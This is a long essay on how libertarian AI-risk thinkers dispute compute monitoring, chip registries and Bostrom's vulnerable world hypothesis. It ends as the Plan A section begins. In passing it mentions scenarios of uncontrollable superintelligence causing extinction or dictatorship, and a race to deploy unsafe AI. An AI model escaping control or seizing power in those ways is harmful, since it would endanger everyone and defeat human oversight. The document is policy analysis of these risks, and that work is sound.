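# Surveillance, civil liberties and the governance of AI risk: the dispute among libertarian-leaning AI-risk thinkers

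## What would be monitored, and why it troubles libertarians

In AI, "compute" means processing power, and compute monitoring is any scheme by which an authority learns who holds the processors that build and run advanced AI systems, where those processors are, or what they are running. Most people who want much more of it belong to the AI-risk community, made up of researchers, writers and forum members who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Many come from rationalist circles, which focus on reasoning well, or effective altruist circles, which focus on doing the most good. The community's main fear is superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially every intellectual task.

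Many AI-risk thinkers are also libertarians, with a strong presumption against state coercion and in favour of property, privacy and free exchange. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) traces this overlap to the Extropians, techno-libertarians who debated superintelligence, life extension and the ideal government for Mars on obscure internet forums from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of halting AI development by treaty, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2019 asked whether survival could ever require mass surveillance.

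### Why chips

An AI system comes from data, algorithms and compute, and from the people who combine them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why data, algorithms and talent are poor targets for anyone who wants to restrain AI development. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm for almost nothing, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit what a government may do to researchers. The remaining input is hardware, and monitoring chips is appealing partly because it spares an authority from monitoring people and ideas.

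Hardware is also a plausible target for monitoring partly because it has mattered a great deal to what AI can do. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or less than a hundredfold over the same period. Developers seem to have made up most of the difference by spending more and wiring more chips together, so a company at the frontier leaves a record of very large purchases.

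The chips are specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100, which often serves as the unit for counting them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. A standard Nvidia system of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000-chip supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues take as their example needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes the largest sites as the size of small cities and says they use as much power as whole power plants produce. Officials can count chips and look up their performance, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Very few firms make the chips. The designers include Nvidia and Huawei,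 and the factories that can produce the designs belong to companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

Knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what its machines are doing. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding out would require owners to monitor and report how their computers are used, which raises privacy concerns, and would require someone to separate AI work from everything else the data centre does. An authority that starts by counting machines therefore has a continuing reason to ask for more information.

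### Six rungs of monitoring

How much more varies a great deal between proposals. The rungs below run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Rung | Whom the authority watches | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip factories and sales | Chip designers, manufacturers and buyers | How many AI chips exist and who bought them |
| 2. Chip location | Whoever holds the chips after the sale | Where each chip is and whether it has moved |
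| 3. Data-centre inspection | Data-centre operators | What hardware a site holds and how secure it is |
| 4. Workloads | AI developers and customers who rent chips | Whether the chips are training a model or running one, and on what scale |
| 5. Content of exchanges with AI | Anyone who uses an AI system | What people ask and what the system answers |
| 6. Individual conduct | Everyone | What people do, with or without AI |

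Some monitoring of sales already exists. Alexander reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to run know-your-customer checks, which identify and record each buyer, and to show that their customers do the same with their own buyers. Location is harder to monitor, because chips travel and change hands. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry. The Chip Security Act in the US Congress concerns location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. Sellers' records could help trace chips already in circulation. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

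Data-centre inspection sends officials onto private premises, though many belong to some of the world's largest companies. Asking about workloads changes the monitoring more sharply, because it extends to the operator's customers. Sastry and colleagues consider both compulsory reports of how much compute a developer uses for training and "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", which aims to check what chips are doing without exposing the customer's secrets. Most AI computation is inference, so an inspector looking for one secret training run is looking at machines that mostly serve ordinary users. In estimates that predate ChatGPT, Nvidia put inference's share at 80 to 90 per cent and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 per cent.

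Companies already read some of what those users write. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. According to Alexander, about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leadership decided against it. In China the state is more directly involved. Hammond describes draft rules from 2023 that would require chatbot providers to verify their users and would forbid content that "subverts state power". He also observes that liberal constitutions push invasive monitoring into private hands more than they prevent it. Neither the Canadian case nor the Chinese rules depended on a chip registry, so a society can come to monitor conversations without first climbing the lower rungs.

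Surveillance of individual conduct is part of preventive policing, because stopping a dangerous act before it happens requires knowing about it in advance. The practical proposals for AI do not go nearly that far, but their critics fear that these milder measures will lead to such surveillance.

### What libertarians have at stake

The most basic libertarian commitment is the presumption against coercion. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky recalls the lesson he took as a child from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's claim that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head: "Government is violence. It may, in some cases, be rightful violence." On this view, even a rule requiring chip buyers to register is a threat of force, and whoever proposes it must justify it.

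Another concern is privacy from search without suspicion. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution grew partly out of colonial anger at general warrants, which let officers search anyone's house for smuggled goods without naming a suspect. Compute monitoring is also suspicionless by design, since it works only if it covers every large holder of chips, including the innocent. The intrusion is small when inspectors examine a hall of servers, but a year of someone's conversations with a chatbot may reveal most of their private life.

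Libertarians also distrust concentrated power, traditionally that of the state. The AI-policy writer Dean Ball, in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), expects that US national-security agencies will try to keep the best AI systems from the public once they grasp what those systems can do. Ball calls this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". Hammond finds a precedent in research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, when the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials more closely. Those politicians were watching their own employees, so the study is only indirect evidence about a state that watches its citizens, but it supports the general expectation that easier monitoring leads to larger government.

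The remaining commitment, which is closer to a prediction, is that governments keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. The United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and it still does. A chip registry meant to prevent superintelligence would have no equivalent of the war's end, because the danger would last as long as someone could build superintelligence.

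### Libertarian except for AI

Some libertarians nevertheless accept controls on AI that they would reject almost anywhere else. Yudkowsky, who counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians" (after Robert Heinlein, a science-fiction novelist many libertarians admire), wants the specialised chips that train and run large AIs gathered into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He thinks the right response to a dangerous product depends on whom it endangers. Danger only to customers who know what they are buying is a matter between them and the company, while danger to bystanders can be handled by different laws in different cities and countries. Products that kill people on the other side of the planet are a matter for treaties, and he puts superintelligence in that class. Ball makes a much narrower exception. "I oppose literally almost all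 AI regulation," he writes, and he also opposes pauses and bans because he is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. But he would have the state help to manage catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants, because the damage could exceed what any company could pay and the state will get involved anyway. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies.

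Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no exception is necessary. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023), he starts from the idea that anyone who risks killing you owes you compensation. Ordinary liability insurance cannot provide this when the risk is to everyone, because an insurer would sell the policy for next to nothing, knowing that nobody would be left to claim. The developer would therefore have to pay people beforehand, in proportion to the risk. On this view, a libertarian can consistently restrict developers who don't pay.

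These arguments answer the presumption against coercion better than they answer the other objections. They justify restraining a person who is building something dangerous, but monitoring falls mainly on people who are not. Yudkowsky defends lawful force because it is predictable and avoidable, in the way that people who pay their taxes don't get shot. But a chip owner who avoids the penalty by obeying the law still has to undergo the inspection.

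The arguments also depend heavily on forecasts. In *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much individual liberty people should give up to reduce AI risk, and replied that they should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. A reader who agrees has no reason to make the exception, or at most has reason to make one like Ball's.

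### From 2019 to Plan A

Bostrom's 2019 paper introduced the vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation very likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Yudkowsky called for specific controls on AI in an article for *Time* on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Yudkowsky explained that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted the large computing clusters shut down and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. "Track all GPUs sold," he wrote, referring to the processors used for most AI training.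 If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The article proposed monitoring chips and data centres, not people's conversations or conduct, and much of the outcry concerned the airstrikes. In an addendum the next day, Yudkowsky wrote that all law rests on force and that honest writers admit it, and he scolded self-described libertarians who had called his proposal "violence". A day later he acknowledged that most international agreements bind only their signatories. He also granted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory, though he cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent.

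In the LessWrong thread on the article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, one objection was the geopolitical danger of "GPU imperialism". Another participant thought the dispute came down to probabilities, since nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk were around 1 per cent and nearly everyone would join the cause if it were 50 per cent or more. In June, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *The Dial of Progress* (2023) why some supporters of technology refused even a narrow exception. In his view, they believed that politics has only one dial, so any warning about AI also strengthens the restrictions on housing, energy and everything else. Mowshowitz would have preferred separate dials, with more caution on AI capabilities and far fewer restrictions elsewhere, but if there were only one dial, he would still have turned it up. In August, Hammond warned that governments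 which come to see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted "to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion".

Yudkowsky's institute later turned the demand into a draft international agreement. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States and China agree to slow AI development under mutual verification and delay superintelligence until 2040. Several critics called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", which prompted Alexander's reply.

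Bostrom's conditional case for surveillance goes furthest, and four other positions stop short of it. Alexander and other defenders of Plan A hold that tracking AI chips is ordinary industrial regulation that most people would never notice. Others accept monitoring only if its technical design limits what the monitor can see. Opponents hold that the monitoring system is itself the danger, because whoever controls it later can use it for other purposes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies, a programme he calls d/acc, so that safety depends less on any central authority.

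## Bostrom's conditional case for preventive surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he credits more to luck than to care, because people can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back.

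Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that then. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only an electric current sent through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have warned other physicists to keep this quiet without spreading the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why. It could have confiscated batteries and glass, but probably only after the first few cities had been destroyed. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, among paid informants and frequent police raids, and the authorities may execute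 people on the spot for holding forbidden materials.

### The hypothesis and its four types

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from "easy nukes". To escape the devastation it predicts, civilisation would almost certainly have to leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects.
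- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so nothing reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. That death toll is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The threshold is well short of extinction, and Bostrom chose it with objectors to surveillance in mind. He presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly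 necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Many libertarians could agree and still dispute who gets to decide what is truly necessary.

Civilisation could be vulnerable in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing, with global governance where some states refuse to police |
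| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause or risk mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and well-coordinated people would still choose to use it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | More caution, if everyone with access shares it |

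Types 2a and 2b need only ordinary motives. Driving, for example, warms the planet because the incentives to drive appeal to almost everyone, and it would not do so if only one person in a million drove. Type 1 is different because hardly anyone would choose to blow up a city. The technology becomes dangerous when so many people can use it that some of them belong to the apocalyptic residual, the few who would make that choice.

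The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would count the technology as Type 1, since only one team has to succeed.

### From easy nukes to preventive policing

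Bostrom argues for policing by elimination. A vulnerable world could in principle save itself by restricting technology, changing what people want, policing extremely well or governing itself globally. Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular lines of research can gain time, but it helps less when the danger lasts for decades or nobody saw it coming.

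Changing motives also achieves little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might take a thousand such people to devastate civilisation, or a hundred, or one, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual changes its size by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the plausible range covers four orders, that would change the outcome in about 7.5 per cent of cases.

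In the easy-nukes case, narrower measures fail. Censorship fails because someone else will make the same discovery. Controls on materials work for enriched uranium but not for glass and batteries, which are everywhere. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are ready to die. That leaves catching attackers before they act, and the police would have to catch almost all of them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, more than 80 cities would still be destroyed. Because the ingredients are household objects, the police would have to see what people do at home.

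Bostrom says that even this conclusion depends on how long an attack with the weapon takes to prepare, whether anyone can observe the preparations, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. A weapon that took two minutes to assemble might defeat any surveillance system. He claims only that a state making full use of present technology could plausibly handle a considerable part of the Type 1 range.

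Watching everyone is much less useful against the other types of vulnerability. Emissions build up slowly, so a government can penalise polluters afterwards, and a few escaping punishment does little harm. The hard part is getting enough states to adopt the rules. In a safe-first-strike world the dangerous actors are themselves states, and a state's power over its own citizens does not restrain it. Bostrom adds that such power may have made wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. An international authority that bans the weapons and inspects as intrusively as necessary would help.

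Some Type 1 dangers require global governance as well as policing. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, every country would have to monitor its population. Bostrom compares a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. For a libertarian, this global requirement may be the most troubling step in the paper, because it removes the option of moving to a freer country.

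### The high-tech panopticon

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones facing all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes that operate around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

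The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers. In a note, Bostrom sketches a version with a kind of jury, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised clip and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them find it suspicious. He explains in another note that he chose the Orwellian name intentionally, to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use the system.

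Bostrom supposes, without offering an estimate, that the cost of this surveillance falls to about $140 per person per year, and says that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of world GDP adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

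Bostrom also gives no number of officers, and the cost depends heavily on how often the software calls for one. If it wrongly flagged each person once in ten years, officers would face more than two million false alarms a day. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### What Bostrom asserts and what he explores

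Bostrom uses the panopticon to illustrate the claim that if the urn contains Type 1 black balls, civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general defence against them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh. The reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

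Bostrom also lists dangers of surveillance and world government. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone. People who feel permanently on the record might become bland and guarded. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom keeps the list short because he considers these dangers well known, and he warns readers not to take its brevity as a sign that they are weak objections.

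But Bostrom goes beyond a bare conditional when he discusses timing. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions, whereas a panopticon would take years to build. A government that waited for proof of the danger would therefore be too late, so Bostrom considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that is fully built but not yet switched on, and quotes a 2013 passage by Julian Sanchez about cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that officials might respect the law for many years, but that the system would be hard to dismantle and too potent a tool in the wrong hands.

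Despite this warning, Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project in calm times might prevent a more reckless one in a crisis. He adds that even if the project made totalitarianism more likely on balance, its protection might be worth that risk.

Readers in the AI-risk community disagree about whether Bostrom's paper in effect recommends mass surveillance. Critics point out that he published it in a policy journal, put a box of policy implications at the top, and closed by telling anyone able to influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes there may be the only general protection. They think some readers will become more open to mass surveillance whatever he intended, and that a policy article needs more than a few sentences on its dangers. Defenders answer that the critics are treating an analysis as a recommendation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye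 Wenjie effect*, Ćirković sides with the defenders on this point, though he criticises the paper on others. He notes that the measures Bostrom discusses would raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

Some critics also complain that "turnkey totalitarianism" became the centrepiece of Bostrom's interviews, but the record only partly supports this. The show notes for *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2019), a podcast by the writer Sam Harris, list "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" among about ten other topics. The phrase does not appear in Amara's transcript of the TED conversation *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), which came a month later. In that conversation, Bostrom described the tag, joked that the friendly name would "make it go down better", and later broke in to stress the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both mass surveillance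 and global governance.

In the paper, Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, mainly in biotechnology, such as tracking key materials, vetting laboratory staff and tightening know-your-customer rules for suppliers. He notes that these would address only some of the dangers, but he does not recommend building the panopticon.

### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

Bostrom accepts that almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but his argument needs only a handful of people who do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so such people do exist. The more important question is whether technology is really putting such weapons within reach of small groups.

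The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2018, when a draft of the paper was circulating. Many people in technology were claiming that guns, germs, hacking and similar technologies let ever smaller groups do ever more harm. Hanson doubted this and had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He later added a comment from Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. Total lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

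This counts against the idea of steadily growing danger from individuals, but it is weaker evidence about sudden discoveries. No one extrapolating from trends in 1930 would have predicted the atomic bomb. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this point in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), recalling that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen also cites the weapons designer Ted Taylor, who said that a crude bomb able to bring down the World Trade Center needed about a dozen kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder, high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Only the plutonium is really hard to get. If there were an easy way to make it, the world would already have been close to Bostrom's scenario.

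Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He suspects that most technologists assume this without arguing for it. He also grants that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies. This weakens the case for surveillance, because the strength of Bostrom's reason for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is. A reader who puts that probability at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 50 per cent have little beyond intuition to persuade each other with.

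Hanson also worried that unlikely but extreme scenarios might be poor guides to policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an extreme scenario that favours more governance against one that favours less. He wanted a search for downsides nobody had yet appreciated, to match Bostrom's search for upsides. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he warned that a world government might rot, lead civilisation to suicide or forbid the colonisation of space. One commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that war is the main cause of mass death, and that international disarmament is a necessary step towards preventing it. Bostrom would presumably answer that he claimed to add one consideration and left the weighing to others. That is fair, but it also means that no policy follows directly from his paper.

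### Steering technology instead

Others object that people should try to make dangerous inventions less likely, or less dangerous, before they start watching everyone. Bostrom partly agrees. He proposed the principle of differential technological development, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. He advises scientists not to work on laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and to work on protections such as better detection of disease outbreaks. But he argues that this is not enough when protective technologies are much harder to invent than destructive ones.

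Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks Bostrom gives up too early. Ćirković argues that the urn makes invention look random, when each technology grows out of earlier ones by steps that engineers can describe. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, rather like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the way a car mechanic can repair a machine with many thousands of parts by using a rough mental map of which parts do what and which tend to fail. Forecasters already use patent analysis, expert surveys and statistical models for particular industries, and Ćirković would combine such methods on a much larger scale.

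But the mechanic's map describes a car that people have already built, while Bostrom's example depends on a fact about nature that nobody knew until they had done the physics. A successful map would also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that research into risks can itself spread dangerous knowledge, and a catalogue of ways for small groups to destroy civilisation would be an extreme case. Its keepers would need the kind of secrecy that did not work for Szilard in the story. Mapping looks more promising for identifying broad areas that need closer attention, such as synthetic biology, than for finding individual black balls.

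Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* takes nearly the opposite approach and recommends faster progress across many fields. Tabarrok argues that dangerous technologies usually have several possible antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered virus. When a black ball appears before its antidote, the world passes through a window of vulnerability, which faster research shortens. If the risk of disaster is 2 per cent for each year a window stays open, civilisation survives a twenty-year window about 67 per cent of the time and a ten-year window about 82 per cent of the time.

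That arithmetic assumes that an antidote protects people as soon as someone invents it. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and doubling the speed of research does not double the speed of factories or treaty negotiations. Faster progress may also mean that more weapons lack an antidote at the same time. Tabarrok could define an antidote as something cheap and quick enough to work in practice. But Bostrom defines a Type 1 technology as one that devastates civilisation by default, so a weapon with an antidote that reliably arrives in time is not a black ball. Their real disagreement is about how often such antidotes are physically possible and economically practical.

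Tabarrok is more convincing about how hard it is for governments to steer technology. Officials who cannot tell good research from bad will delay some antidotes along with the weapons. A ban on laser enrichment would bind companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want cheaper nuclear power, while North Korea and Iran ignored it, so the most dangerous users could move ahead. This is a good objection to unverified bans, but a supporter of inspections could use the same example to explain why a ban needs monitoring.

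### Surveillance states as a catastrophe

In the objection closest to libertarian concerns, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely, even setting aside the misery of living under constant surveillance. Many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving people inside their own borders. To prevent dangerous inventions for centuries, a world state would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and hold back any progress that might create rivals. It would also want the most destructive weapons for itself. Tabarrok compares it to a misaligned AI, which would seek power whatever its final goal.

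He adds that having the power to solve a problem does not make a government want to solve it. Existing states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the beneficiaries are organised and the victims are not. A world state would have more layers of bureaucracy, and its voters would have even less reason to follow what it did. The economist Bryan Caplan had reached a similar conclusion on Econlib (2005), calling movement towards world government the great political danger because it could let totalitarianism last.

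Bostrom's paper contains two replies. He argues for a narrow capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly rejects, rather than a state that manages all research. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each sees only what it legitimately needs. Neither reply fully answers Tabarrok. Cameras that can detect bomb-making in a kitchen can also detect a political meeting there, and the narrow purpose lasts only as long as the people in charge respect it. Bostrom himself says that the likelihood of such safeguards working in practice needs further study, and that even an uncorrupted system might inspire copies without them. For most of his essay, Tabarrok treats a permanent world government as the only alternative, but he allows that moderate international policing of nuclear weapons and other outstanding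 risks might bring real benefits with much smaller drawbacks.

Ćirković argues that surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the mechanism after Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance would then produce more would-be destroyers, who would be a reason for still more surveillance. He concludes that preventing totalitarianism deserves extra priority because it also shrinks the residual, and that governments should invest in deradicalisation.

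The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and he offers no estimate of how many real terrorists fit the pattern. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose radicalism came from environmental ideology. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the point, because if halving the residual hardly reduces the risk, a surveillance state that doubled it would hardly increase the risk, at least through this mechanism. The direct harm such a state does to its citizens seems a better reason to fear it.

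Nielsen finds the panopticon repellent and suspects that there are alternatives, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats and still guarantee liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible. One reason for hope, he says, is that technology companies seem to have done individuals much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Another is that designers still have obvious improvements to try, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition.

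The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot imprison anyone and operates under courts and elections that the Stasi never faced. Bostrom and Sanchez warn about what happens to the stored power when those restraints fail. Nielsen leaves the design for later work, so for now he offers a goal for researchers more than an answer to Tabarrok.

### How far the argument applies to AI

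Most of the paper's examples involve bombs or germs, and it clearly mentions superintelligence only once. In a note, Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He classes this as a Type 2a vulnerability, which arises from the incentives of a few powerful actors. In a TED talk, according to Amara's transcript, he also named artificial general intelligence among the technologies that could make mass destruction easy, which is a Type 1 vulnerability. The two classifications lead to very different amounts of surveillance.

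If dangerous AI is a Type 2a problem, the freedom tag is close to useless. The actors who matter are a small number of companies and governments, and their data centres are too large and use too much electricity to hide in a home. The remedy for this type of problem is an agreement between states, enforced by inspections. Bostrom thought domestic surveillance might help a little by making arms agreements easier to verify, but he thought it equally plausible that stronger control over citizens would make conflict between states worse. A person could therefore accept his whole argument, apply it to AI, and support a chip registry and data-centre inspections while opposing any monitoring of what individuals say or do.

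Similarly, Bostrom said in the TED conversation that it might be better to have DNA synthesis machines in four or five places in the world, where laboratories would send their designs, than in every laboratory. Society could then tighten control at these few choke points if it ever had to. The supply of AI chips already has such choke points because so few firms can make them.

The case changes if AI training comes within individuals' reach, because searching homes for computers would then be the counterpart of the household searches in the easy-nukes story. It also changes if widely available AI systems can guide a small group through making a pathogen. The pathogen is then the black ball, and AI makes it easy to produce. An authority trying to prevent this would have reason to examine users' requests as well as chips, although it could also concentrate on the laboratories and suppliers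 that an attacker would need.

The two cases also differ in motive, since the panopticon is meant for people whom no punishment can deter. Someone who builds an uncontrollable superintelligence need not belong to the apocalyptic residual, and may want profit or prestige and believe the system is safe. Far more people have those motives than want to destroy the world. But companies that want profit respond to fines, confiscation and prison, so a government has less need to watch everyone in advance. However, one uncontrollable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case deterrence would have to work on every capable developer, including states.

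Finally, the panopticon would itself run on AI. Tabarrok objects that a system that monitors what nearly every human sees, and can send armed police after anyone it flags as suspicious, would be a massive AI risk. Bostrom also notes that if a centralised AI police force could crush any resistance and robots could replace workers, rulers would have fewer practical reasons not to kill large numbers of their own people. He adds that many of the same scenarios would also weaken their motive to do so. Inspectors who count chips and check data centres would not need such a system.

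## The case that chip controls are ordinary industrial regulation

Plan A relies on inspectors of that kind. It is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a forecast, *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In that forecast, superintelligence leads to either human extinction or a global dictatorship, and Plan A describes a future that avoids both. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they did, he thought there was roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are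 worse.

### Plan A in outline

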